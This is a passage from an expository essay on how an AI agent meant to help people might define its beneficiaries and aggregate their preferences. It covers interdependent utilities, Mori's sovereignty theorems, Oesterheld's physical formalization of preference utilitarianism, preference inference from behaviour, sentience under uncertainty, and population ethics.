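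dᵢ > the sum of aᵢⱼ × dⱼ over everyone else.

Choosing the d's amounts to choosing units. The condition is that, in some units, each person's weights on other people add up to less than 1.

For two people this reduces to ab < 1. Ann's weight can be 3 if Carl's is 0.2, since their product is 0.6. A weight of 3 doesn't show that Ann loves Carl more than herself, because measuring her utility in units four times as large turns the weights into 0.75 and 0.8. A change of units alters a and b but not their product, so the condition avoids the problem of scale that made "add the other's utility" incomplete.

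Weights that are small enough for two people can be too large for a group. If three friends each put a weight of 0.6 on each of the others, the product of the weights in every pair is 0.36, which is below 1 as required, but each friend's weights add up to 1.2. If each friend has a payoff of 1, then each friend's utility U satisfies U = 1 + 1.2U, so U is −5. When everybody in a group of n people puts the same weight on everybody else, that weight has to be below 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is 0.0001 in a town of 10,001 people.

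This limits how concern can be written down, not how much people can care. If Ann maximises u₁ + 2u₂ and Carl maximises u₂ + 2u₁, each cares more about the other's payoff than their own, and the two goals are consistent because neither refers to the other. They will only disagree about who gets the last slice of cake, because each wants the other to have it. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, identified this "puzzling case" and showed that, if we assume it doesn't arise, a market in which pairs of people also make voluntary gifts has an equilibrium.

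### Saints, and a man who wants a bad life

Philip Trammell (2018) described a city of saints, where the city's ranking combines the residents' rankings, and each resident's ranking is simply the city's. If the city prefers building a park to building a library, so does every saint, and combining their rankings gives the park. The same argument works for the library, so the residents' preferences don't determine which to build, just as nothing determined the utilities of two people who cared only about each other.

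Suppose that 99 of a city's 100 residents are saints, who want whatever the city wants, and the other is an ordinary man, Ed, who wants the library. If the city's utility G is the average of everyone's, and Ed's is e, then G = (99 × G + e) ÷ 100, which gives G = e, so Ed's preferences alone determine the city's. This satisfies the saints too. But suppose that all 99 saints have toothache and Ed would like a second television. An agent that goes by preferences alone buys the television, because the saints have no preferences about their own teeth. If the agent instead counts how well each person's own life goes, the saints' toothaches matter again and the problem disappears.

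The philosopher Ben Bradley (2009) studied a loop that involves only one person. A man wants his life to go badly, and how well it goes depends on how far he gets what he wants. Suppose his other desires leave him at −2, where anything below zero is a bad life, and this desire adds 5 if he gets his wish and subtracts 5 if he doesn't. If his life is bad, he gets his wish, which puts him at +3 and makes his life good. If his life is good, he doesn't get his wish, which puts him at −7 and makes his life bad, so no level is consistent. The paradox arises only when the desire is strong enough to change whether his life is good or bad. If it added or subtracted only 1, he would get his wish and be at −1, which is still a bad life.

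A defender of preference-based goals can say that these puzzles resemble the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and come from self-reference in general. Someone may believe that this very belief is false, but nobody concludes that true beliefs can't be part of a good life. This defence of the theory seems right, but it helps an engineer less, because an agent facing Bradley's man has to do something, and its goal leaves the value of his life undefined.

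### Counting the same person twice

Suppose there are no loops. Ann cares only about her own payoff, and Carl and Dora each add half of Ann's payoff to their own. An agent that wants to help all three adds up their utilities:

u(Ann) + [u(Carl) + ½u(Ann)] + [u(Dora) + ½u(Ann)] = 2u(Ann) + u(Carl) + u(Dora).

Ann's payoff counts twice, because the agent counts it once for Ann and half again for each of her friends, Carl and Dora. If a treatment would raise Ann's payoff by 6 or Carl's by 10, the agent gives it to Ann, because twice 6 is more than 10. The payoff of someone equally ill with no friends would count only once. If Carl and Dora disliked Ann and each subtracted half her payoff instead, her payoff would not count at all.

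Mutual concern has a similar effect. Adding the two solutions for Ann and Carl gives a total proportional to (1 + b) × u₁ + (1 + a) × u₂. If Ann's weight on Carl (a) is 0.5 and his weight on her (b) is 0.1, the total gives her payoff a weight of 1.1 and his a weight of 1.5, so the payoff of the person who cares more counts for less. One defense is that Ann already gets part of what she wants when Carl does well. But the rule also rewards people for caring less about others, or for claiming to care less.

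In 1993 the economist Paul Milgrom argued against including people's concern for others in welfare analysis, because doing so counts the same consumption twice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also discussed double counting as an objection to utilitarianism. Environmental economists who debated the point with Milgrom found it hard to accept that cost-benefit studies should ignore altruistic values. If Carl would pay to have Ann's street lit, it is not obvious why his reason for paying should matter.

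Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that one should add up only private valuations if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. Suppose a footbridge costs $150 and would give Ann and Carl $60 worth of use each. Each also values a dollar's worth of benefit to the other at 50 cents. Each could then truthfully say the bridge is worth $60 + $30 = $90 to them, for a total of $180, so it seems worth building. But if they split the bill equally, each pays $75 for $60 worth of use and loses $15. Including concern for the other's loss, each is worse off by $15 + $7.50 = $22.50. Any other split also leaves at least one of them worse off, even counting altruism, because their private losses always add up to $30. The $180 total is misleading because it includes each person's concern for the other's benefit but omits their concern for the other's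 share of the bill.

This argument fails if the concern is paternalistic. Suppose Ann wants Carl to use the bridge because walking is good for him, and she doesn't care how much he pays. Then her extra $30 isn't offset by any concern about his payment, and leaving it out ignores something she wants.

Excluding a beneficiary's altruistic preferences can also override what he wants most. Suppose an agent has $1,000 to spend on Mr Diaz, who needs a dentist but would rather send the money to the school in the village where he grew up. An agent that counts only his self-regarding preferences pays the dentist. Ignoring his preference matters less if he would rather spend the money on his daughter and she is also a beneficiary, because the agent already counts her needs for her own sake. It matters most when he cares about people or causes that the agent doesn't otherwise count. Whether ignoring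 that concern means failing to benefit him depends on how welfare is measured.

### Sovereignty

In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, the economist John Mori reaches exclusion from a different starting point, the principle that people should decide matters that affect only themselves. In his model, a social outcome is a list with one individual outcome for each person. Everyone has preferences over lotteries between whole lists, so Ann can care about Carl's entry as well as her own. "Society" has such preferences too, and all of these preferences meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory. An agent acting for a group can take the place of society.

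The model assumes that individuals satisfy a condition called mutual independence. Suppose one coin flip gives either both Ann and Carl a prize or neither, while another gives the prize to exactly one of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning under either flip. Mutual independence requires Ann to be indifferent between the flips, and more generally not to care how her own outcome is correlated with other people's. She may still care a great deal about Carl, and about how his outcome is correlated with Dora's. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that the condition holds exactly when her utility is a sum of two parts, one for her own outcome (her self-regarding utility) and one for everybody else's. The assumption excludes some familiar people, such as the recipient who resented having less than the giver and felt guilty about having more. That recipient would much prefer the flip that treats both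 alike.

The sovereignty axiom covers pairs of lotteries in which only one person's prospects differ, while everyone else faces the same joint lottery in both. Society must rank the two as that person does, which means deferring to that person's attitude to risk. If society and a passenger agree that a serious injury is bad, but society imposes a seatbelt because it is more cautious than the passenger, it violates sovereignty. Sen's older condition of *Liberalism* was much weaker, since it gave each person the final say over only one pair of alternatives.

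Mori's Theorem 1 states that, given mutual independence, society respects sovereignty if and only if its utility is

w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ,

where each s is one person's self-regarding utility and every weight w is positive. Other-regarding preferences can influence the weights, but otherwise they drop out, even from choices that affect everybody.

This follows from an axiom about one person at a time by a short argument. Suppose two lotteries give Ann the same chances and everyone else the same joint chances, and differ only in how her luck is correlated with theirs. Ann is indifferent between them by mutual independence. The others face the same lottery either way, so by sovereignty society must be indifferent too. Society's utility therefore also splits into a part for Ann's outcome and a part for the rest. When only her outcome varies, society must follow her preferences, so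 its part for her must be a positive multiple of her self-regarding utility (plus a constant, which affects no choice). Repeating this for each person gives the weighted sum.

The sovereignty axiom has less force when one person's outcome can't change without changing someone else's. If three people must fill three houses, nobody can move unless someone else does, so the axiom never applies and any social ranking of the allocations is allowed. If there is also a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time and the theorem holds again. Similarly, the axiom never applies when an agent must divide exactly $1,000 among the Diazes, but the theorem holds if the agent may keep some of the money.

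Sovereignty also needs care when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 50%, 25% and 25%, while Carl thinks they are 25%, 25% and 50%. Two plans award prizes according to the weather.

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | both win | only Ann wins | nobody wins |
| Plan G | nobody wins | only Carl wins | both win |

Ann's probabilities give Carl a 50% chance under either plan, and give her a 75% chance under F and a 25% chance under G. She concludes that the choice affects only her and that society should choose F. Carl's probabilities imply that the choice affects only him and that society should choose G. Society can't defer to both, so Mori applies sovereignty only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. With the mild extra assumption that somebody has at least some interest in their own outcome, society's utility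 is again a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities. Its probabilities are a combination of the individuals' probabilities, with coefficients that add up to 1.

### Weights taken from people's concern for each other

Theorem 1 leaves the weights undetermined. In Mori's Theorem 2, the weights come from the trade-offs people already make between others, such as when they choose one charity over another. This theorem needs the stronger assumption that everyone gives everyone else's self-regarding utility some positive weight, however small. That assumption rules out hatred, complete indifference and paternalism.

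The theorem applies to groups of at least three people and uses three conditions. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society has them too. Second, society's ranking doesn't depend on which person holds which preferences. Third, when only some people's outcomes are at stake, society's ranking depends only on how everyone ranks those people's outcomes. For example, society's comparison of school places for Ann and Carl shouldn't change because Dora has changed her mind about her own school. The only rule that meets all three conditions gives each person a weight equal to the geometric mean of the weights that everyone, including that person, puts on them.

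In Mori's three-person example, with names added, the weights are as follows.

| | On Ann | On Carl | On Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl's weights | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Dora's weights | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society's weights | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Carl's social weight is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8, which is 1/2.

An ordinary average of the trade-offs would give contradictory results. Ann weighs Carl and Dora equally, Carl weighs himself 8 times as much as Dora, and Dora weighs Carl 1/8 as much as herself. The ratios of Carl's weight to Dora's average about 3, so Carl would count about three times as much as Dora. But the ratios of Dora's weight to Carl's also average about 3, so Dora would count about three times as much as Carl. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. It also gives the same social ranking regardless of the units used for each person's utility.

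The rule makes a person's weight depend on who cares about them. If Dora cared about Carl as much as Ann does, his weight would double. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit prejudices about race, gender or class, and that someone with many friends or a large family could count for more than someone without them. The weights therefore bring back the earlier complaint about double counting. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting Theorem 1 but getting its weights from somewhere else.

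### Giving up the Pareto principle

The geometric rule violates the Pareto principle. Suppose a plan takes 17 units of self-regarding utility from Ann and gives Carl and Dora 16 each. Ann gains −17 + 16 + 16 = 15 by her own weights, and Carl and Dora each gain −17 + 16 + 2 = 1 by theirs. Everyone therefore wants the plan, but its social score is −17 + 8 + 8 = −1, so the rule rejects it.

Different weights would solve this case, since a society that weighed all three equally would accept the plan. Other conflicts remain whatever the weights. Suppose Ann, Carl and Dora ride bicycles. Each loses 1 by wearing a helmet and gains 1 in peace of mind for each of the others who wears one. If all three wear helmets, each is better off by −1 + 2 = 1 than if nobody does, so by the Pareto principle three helmets are better than none. If Ann then takes hers off, only her outcome changes and she prefers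 the change, so by sovereignty it is an improvement. The same is true when Carl takes his off, and then Dora. By sovereignty, then, no helmets are better than three, so no consistent ranking can satisfy both principles.

In *The Ethical Mirror*, Eden and Piacquadio (2025) keep the Pareto principle and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They show that a social ranking satisfying the principle must closely mirror people's ethical views. For example, people's aversion to income inequality among strangers tightly limits how heavily the social ranking can penalize that inequality. If people are paternalistic about one another's choices, the social ranking must be paternalistic too. Mori describes the two results as complementary, because a Paretian society largely ignores self-regarding preferences, while a sovereign one largely ignores all other preferences.

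In a simple sum of everyone's utilities, people's preferences about others can outweigh their preferences about themselves. Suppose that in a city of a million cyclists, each person loses 1 unit of utility by wearing a helmet and gains 0.01 from each other person's helmet. If Carl wears a helmet, he loses 1 and the others gain a total of about 10,000. In a large population, even weak preferences about others can have this effect, because so many people hold them about each person.

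For an agent that is supposed to help people, this seems a stronger reason than double counting to leave such preferences out. Leaving them out also removes the circles and lets the saints' toothaches count. The drawback is that if the three cyclists drew up an agreement to wear helmets, an agent that maximised the sum of their self-regarding utilities would have a reason to stop them from signing it.

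## Identifying beneficiaries and their preferences in a physical world

Mori's theorem, like the other formulas so far, starts from a list of people and a utility function for each. Economists can usually take the list for granted, because they already know who lives in the city they are studying. A complete physical description of that city would give only the position and motion of every particle. It wouldn't list the residents or their utility functions, so an agent with only that description couldn't add the utilities up.

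niplav (2023), an essayist who writes under that name, splits the difficulty in two. The identification problem is which physical systems have preferences, and the location problem is where in those systems the preferences are. Behaviour alone doesn't identify the right systems, because everything behaves in some way. A marble that has rolled to the bottom of a bowl and stays there would count as having got what it wanted.

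Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) tries to define this goal entirely in physical terms and does not require a list of persons.

### A world made of cells

Real physics is too complicated for a first attempt, so Oesterheld uses a cellular system. It has a set of cells, a finite set of states that each cell can be in, and a rule that turns each state of the whole world into the next one. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, where every cell on a grid is alive or dead and its neighbours determine its next state. Oesterheld's definition doesn't require a grid or neighbours.

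A *space* is any finite set of cells. A *structure* assigns a state to each cell in a space. If cells are either black or white, a space of three cells can hold 2³ = 8 different structures. A person in such a world would be a very large structure that changes from step to step. A *history* is the sequence of world states from the start onwards.

Utility functions in this model assign a number to each entire history, so a structure can have preferences about distant cells or about what happens after it no longer exists.

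### From a pattern to a preference

Oesterheld asks how we would study a very odd organism. We might put it in different environments and see how it changes them. If some quantity keeps rising, perhaps the organism wants it to rise. But entropy rises almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so rising entropy is poor evidence that the organism wants it. We would also distrust a very complicated or oddly specific goal, even if it fitted what we observed.

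Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, takes care of all this:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) ÷ P(structure).

P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of the utility function u before anyone looks at the structure. P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure at this time step. Nobody needs to have actually chosen the structure. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" and "whoever chose this structure was trying to maximise u" as the same hypothesis because the second wording describes a process that could have produced the data.

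In an invented example, a structure of three cells sits next to a cell called the lamp. Under this world's rule, two of the structure's eight possible patterns keep the lamp on and the other six leave it off. Two candidate utility functions each have a prior of 0.5. One is 1 if the lamp stays on and 0 otherwise. The other is always 0.

Suppose that an agent who wants the lamp on picks a pattern that works 80% of the time, so it picks each of the two with probability 0.4. An indifferent agent picks each of the eight with probability 0.125. If the structure is one of the two that work, then

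P(lamp | structure) = (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5) ≈ 0.76.

If six of the eight patterns had kept the lamp on, the first agent would have picked each of them with probability only 0.133, and the answer would have been about 0.52. A result that most patterns would bring about is weak evidence of what a structure wants, which is the point about entropy.

The welfare of a structure is then the average of the candidate utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

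welfare in history h = sum over all u of P(u | structure) × u(h).

In the example, this average is 0.76 if the lamp stays on and 0 if it doesn't. Oesterheld stresses that only the structure exists, with no hidden true utility function, and that the probabilities measure how well the structure suits each goal.

The final step adds up welfare over every time step and every structure that exists at that step. The sum covers every pattern on every finite set of cells, so nobody has to list the beneficiaries. Oesterheld expects that meaningless patterns won't favour one history over another, since they should mostly get constant utility functions.

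### What the formula leaves open

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the wish for a lit lamp had a prior probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its posterior probability would be 0.26 instead of 0.76. Oesterheld suggests a prior based on simplicity, which assigns lower probability to utility functions that require longer programs to compute. This prior is principled, but no computer can calculate it exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language.

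The prior must also determine how much each structure counts. Agents with utility functions u and 2u would choose the same structures, so no evidence can favour one function over the other, yet 2u counts twice as much in the total. Oesterheld notes this but sets aside the problem of comparing individuals, hoping that treating them all by the same procedure is fair enough.

Calculating P(structure | u) requires a theory of rational choice, and decision theorists disagree about which is right. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take either a closed box or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because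 people who do so nearly always get the $1 million. A structure that takes one box is therefore good evidence of a desire for money under the evidential theory, but poor evidence under the causal one.

The total can also be infinite. Suppose the world never ends, and total welfare is 1 at every step in one history, while in another it is 2 for the first ten steps and 1 after that. Both totals are infinite, but the second history is clearly better. Oesterheld proposes subtracting one history from the other term by term, which here gives a difference of 10. This fails when the differences have no sum, as when they alternate between +1 and −1 forever, or when their sum depends on the order of the terms. In such cases, he suggests treating the histories as incomparable or roughly equally good.

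### Pebbles and lighthouses

The assumption that meaningless structures drop out seems to me the weakest part of the proposal as it stands. Take a pebble that an agent would be equally likely to choose whatever it wanted, so that P(pebble | u) is the same number q for every u. Then

P(u | pebble) = q × P(u) ÷ q = P(u).

The pebble just keeps the prior. It gets a constant utility function only to the extent that the prior already favoured one.

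Suppose the prior assigns each pebble an 11% probability of wanting the lamp on, 10% of wanting it off and 79% of being indifferent. Each pebble's welfare is then 0.11 with the lamp on and 0.10 with it off. Across a thousand pebbles, total welfare is 10 units higher with the lamp on, while a creature that certainly wants darkness loses only 1, so the agent leaves the lamp on.

The pebbles' preferences would cancel out under a perfectly balanced prior. But a world of 100 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ spaces, or about 10³⁰, and nearly all of them are scattered cells that no one would call an object, so even a tiny imbalance in the prior could outweigh everything else. Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the total is incomputable.

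Useful objects cause the opposite problem. Someone who wants ships to arrive safely is far more likely to choose a lighthouse than someone who doesn't care, so the formula assigns the lighthouse a strong preference for safe shipping. This happens because the formula doesn't distinguish a structure's own goal from the goal of whoever chose it. That seems wrong for a lighthouse, whose purpose belongs to its builders.

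Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to deal with the pebbles. Like Oesterheld, they start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But they add a rival hypothesis, that the thing is a device that maps inputs to outputs by some rule. Each hypothesis starts with probability one half, and the one that predicts the behaviour better becomes more probable.

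For example, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give its exact path. If each of ten observed positions were three times as probable under Newton's laws as under that goal, the odds against the stone being an agent would be 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) to 1. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is far easier to describe as trying to win than as a list of rules. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving among coloured balloons on a small grid. Some of its paths fitted a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it, and others fitted an agent heading for a balloon.

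*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a graded measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves one way. One hypothesis is that the mouse is pursuing the cheese with some degree of skill, and the other is that it moves at random. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under the first hypothesis minus that under the second. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. Unlike Oesterheld's total, the score doesn't change if the utility function is doubled. It is also always zero for outcomes that the system can't affect, so a pebble would score zero for the lamp.

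The score is less useful as a measure of how much a beneficiary should count. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign when a system does worse than chance. And since the score measures evidence, it can grow with every decision. Ten perfect choices between left and right can score ten times as much as one without making the mouse ten times as important.

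Both methods also require someone to pick out the system first. Oesterheld avoided this by including every possible structure, and so ended up with the scattered cells. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's internal states could consistently represent beliefs, with actions that are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. There is still no agreed definition of goals and beliefs, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a precise one among the things mathematicians might supply.

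### Preferences or mistakes

Suppose the agent has somehow identified which particles make up Mr Diaz, who buys cigarettes every day. Each row of this table gives a possible reason, and each reason would lead a helpful agent to do something different.

| What he wants | How he pursues it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Competently | Buy him cigarettes |
| To be healthy | Gives in to cravings | Pay for help with quitting |
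| Nothing | Acts from habit | Nothing |
| The opposite of what he seems to want | Gets everything backwards | Keep cigarettes away from him, along with everything else he seeks |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. An observer who knows a person's complete behaviour, including what they would do in situations that never arise, still has to split it into p and R.

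Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. A helper that doesn't know the reward function therefore risks doing a lot of harm. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret, or shortfall from the best it could have done, is at least half the largest regret possible.

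Scientists have the same kind of problem whenever several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any such program has to contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour. But once it has the behaviour, it can produce these absurd pairs with very little extra code:

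- a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the *lowest* reward, and a reward of −1 for doing whatever the person does.

These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. Also, if p and R are the correct planner and reward function, reversing both gives a pair that describes someone who hates everything he appears to love and fails to avoid it. The reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour, and its description is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

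This result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0. The further claim that the correct pair is *more* complicated than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A correct planner would need to account for the size of this effect and for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

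Critics answer that a correct pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people do have goals and plan for them, a program that models their goals and planning might be shorter than any program that leaves them out. The absurd pairs would be slightly longer than the correct one, because they would have to compute the behaviour first and then add something. This seems to me a fair objection to the conjecture, but it is weaker against the reversed pair, since "maximise reward" and "minimise cost" are about equally long to write.

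Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody believes. One could split the history of the universe into an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists mainly want predictions, and two theories that differ by a double negation predict the same events. A helper needs the reward function itself, and would act in opposite ways depending on which of the two reversed pairs it took the reward function from.

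Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions that don't come from observation and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an engineer can build them in. A weak one is that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which rules out the reversed pair in most cases. Oesterheld makes a much stronger one when he assumes that the chooser is approximately rational. His formula then gives definite answers, but it will tend to count any systematic weakness as a preference, including Mr Diaz's smoking.

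With the right assumptions, mistakes can even be informative. In a grid experiment in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always walks round a hole to the larger of two rewards, so the route shows nothing about whether the smaller one is worth anything. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward whenever it isn't zero. An observer who knows that this person is short-sighted learns more. But knowing the kind of mistake is the hard part. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume people are neutral about risk, although they often aren't. (An agent can also ask, or learn by working with the person, which a later section covers.)

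### Having preferences or having feelings

Even a perfect test for preferences might pick out the wrong beneficiaries. For example, a factory run by software might turn everything its owner supplies into paperclips. It might plan years ahead, find new suppliers when old ones fail and repair itself, all without feeling anything. By most of the tests above, the factory would have a strong preference for paperclips, but it is hard to see why an altruist should satisfy that preference for the factory's sake.

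Now suppose the software feels hope when it expects more paperclips and dread when it expects a shortage. Many people would feel some pull to help it, even if it would never find out. Its goal is the same as before, but it is now *sentient*, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad to it.

A defender of preferences can object that this is arbitrary. If satisfying a preference is good because somebody has it, it shouldn't matter what having the preference feels like. Oesterheld also argues, on practical grounds, that sentience, personhood, free will and being alive are hard to define for every physical system, especially as yes-or-no properties, whereas suitability for a goal comes in degrees and has at least the outline of a formula.

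But if having a preference only means that a goal helps to predict a thing's behaviour, the list of beneficiaries becomes very long. A forest fire spreads toward dry wood and jumps across roads. Viruses, corporations and economies also behave in some ways as if they had goals. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other living organisms as agents. niplav observes that evolution is rather like an agent too, and we surely have no duty to spend resources on copying DNA for it. A stricter test would exclude the fire, because physics predicts its path better than any goal does, but would keep the factory.

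A test based on behaviour can also leave out someone who plainly matters. A patient who is awake and in agony during surgery, but completely paralysed, can do nothing about whether she gets pain relief. Her goal-directedness with respect to pain relief is therefore zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

These cases persuade me that sentience is the better test of who counts, although it is harder to apply. Adopting it doesn't commit anyone to the view that only feelings matter. An agent could use sentience to decide who the beneficiaries are and then give them what they want, including things they will never experience. Mr Diaz counts because he can suffer, and what he wants might still be a school in a village he will never see again. (Oesterheld has also proposed a formal definition of happiness, which belongs with the question of what benefits someone.)

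### When sentience is uncertain

Nobody knows for certain whether shrimps are sentient. An agent that maximises expected utility can act without settling the question. Suppose it values relief from pain at v if the animal is sentient and at 0 if it isn't, and the probability of sentience is p. The expected value of the relief is

p × v + (1 − p) × 0 = p × v.

The probability of sentience therefore works as a weight. If sentience comes in degrees, the weight is the expected degree instead. For example, a 50% chance of no sentience and a 50% chance of one-fifth of full sentience give a weight of 0.1.

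Suppose an agent can either spare 1,000 shrimps a painful death or cure 80 people's headaches. Assume that curing one headache is worth 1 unit, that sparing one shrimp is also worth 1 unit if shrimps are sentient, and that the probability that they are is 0.1. Sparing the shrimps then has an expected value of 100 units and curing the headaches 80, so an agent that maximizes expected value spares the shrimps. There is a 90% chance that this helps nobody, and the large number of shrimps doesn't reduce that risk, because either all of them are sentient or none are.

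A weight of 0.1 here reflects uncertainty about whether shrimps are sentient, not a judgment that their pain matters a tenth as much as the same pain in a person. If shrimps are sentient, their pain matters just as much, and better evidence could move the weight to nearly 1 or nearly 0. Oesterheld's probabilities are different because, on his account, there is no further fact about a structure's preferences to discover.

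Multiplying each structure's welfare by the probability that it is sentient would reduce the influence of pebbles and scattered cells on the total, but wouldn't remove it. If a random scatter of cells had one chance in a trillion of being sentient, 10³⁰ such scatters would count for as much as 10¹⁸ beings that are certainly sentient. An agent could ignore every probability below some threshold, but then someone has to choose the threshold, and a being whose probability fell just below it would get no help.

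## Beneficiaries whose existence or number depends on the choice

Suppose the Diazes would like a fourth child, and the agent can pay for the fertility treatment they need. The child would have a good life, and the other three would each have a little less. The goal "do what is best for the family" does not settle what the agent should do, because the family will have six members if the child is born and five if not. If the child is never born, that child does not exist to be worse off.

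When the same people exist whatever the agent does, maximising their total welfare and maximising their average welfare lead to the same choices, since the average is the total divided by a fixed number. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a rule for a fixed group therefore doesn't determine what to do when the group can grow. Even if an agent helped a thousand families of fixed size, its choices wouldn't show which of the two it was maximising.

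### Three rules on one island

Ten people live on an island, each with a lifetime welfare of 8. An agent can arrange for ten more people to be born there, each with a lifetime welfare of 3, without affecting the first ten. In this example, welfare is comparable between people, and zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a life at 3 is worth living.

| Rule | Ten people at 8 | Ten at 8 and ten at 3 | Add them? |
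|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 | 110 | Yes |
| Average welfare | 8 | 5.5 | No |
| Critical level of 4 | 10 × (8 − 4) = 40 | 40 + 10 × (3 − 4) = 30 | No |

The critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and then adds up the results. With a critical level of 4, a new life makes the outcome better only if its welfare is above 4.

How adding people changes the total depends on where the zero is. If we subtract 5 from every number on the island, the first ten people are at 3 and the new ones at −2, so adding the new people lowers the total from 30 to 10. The average falls by 2.5 on either scale. Utilities derived from attitudes to gambles have an arbitrary zero, so we can't use them to compare totals for groups of different sizes until we decide which life counts as zero. The critical-level rule is the total rule with the zero moved up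 to 4.

### What each rule costs

Under the total rule, 1,000 people at 0.1 are better than the ten islanders at 8, because the totals are 100 and 80. The rule implies that a large enough population of barely good lives is better than a small group, however good the lives in that group are. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, paraphrases Parfit's description of such lives as assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

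The average rule avoids this but can require creating people who suffer. If ten people live in torment at −8, adding ten more at −6 raises the average to −7, so under this rule the agent should create them.

The average and critical-level rules also share a problem. Suppose the agent must add either ten people at 3 or one person at −5 to the island. The average is 5.5 with the ten and about 6.8 with the one. The critical-level value is 30 with the ten and 31 with the one. Both rules rank creating one person with a terrible life above creating ten people with lives worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

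The critical-level rule also has a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, since 1,000 people at 4.1 are worth 100 and the islanders only 40. Raising the critical level until a life just above it is clearly good makes this easier to accept, but the rule then treats more good lives as bad additions, which makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

The average rule also depends, oddly, on people the agent can't affect. If 10,000 people elsewhere live at 2, adding the ten islanders at 3 raises the world average from 2.006 to 2.007, so the agent should add them after all. With so many people in the background, the average rule behaves almost like a critical-level rule whose critical level is 2. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that a wide range of rules converge in this way with rules that add up a value for each life.

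Some theories compromise between total and average welfare. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplied average welfare by a number that grows with the population up to a ceiling. In one version, this number is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three, with a ceiling of 10. Arrhenius applies this version to a world with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so this version implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider found a formula that avoids both conclusions by giving the most weight to the happiest person and progressively less to each person after that. With weights of 1 and 0.9, it ranks two people at 15 and 4.5 (19.05) above two people at 10 (19), although the equal pair has more total welfare. Sider rejected the formula for this reason.

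### Being neutral about new people

Many people would say that the agent has no reason to create the extra islanders, since it lets nobody down by not doing so. Jan Narveson described himself as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call rules of this kind *person-affecting*.

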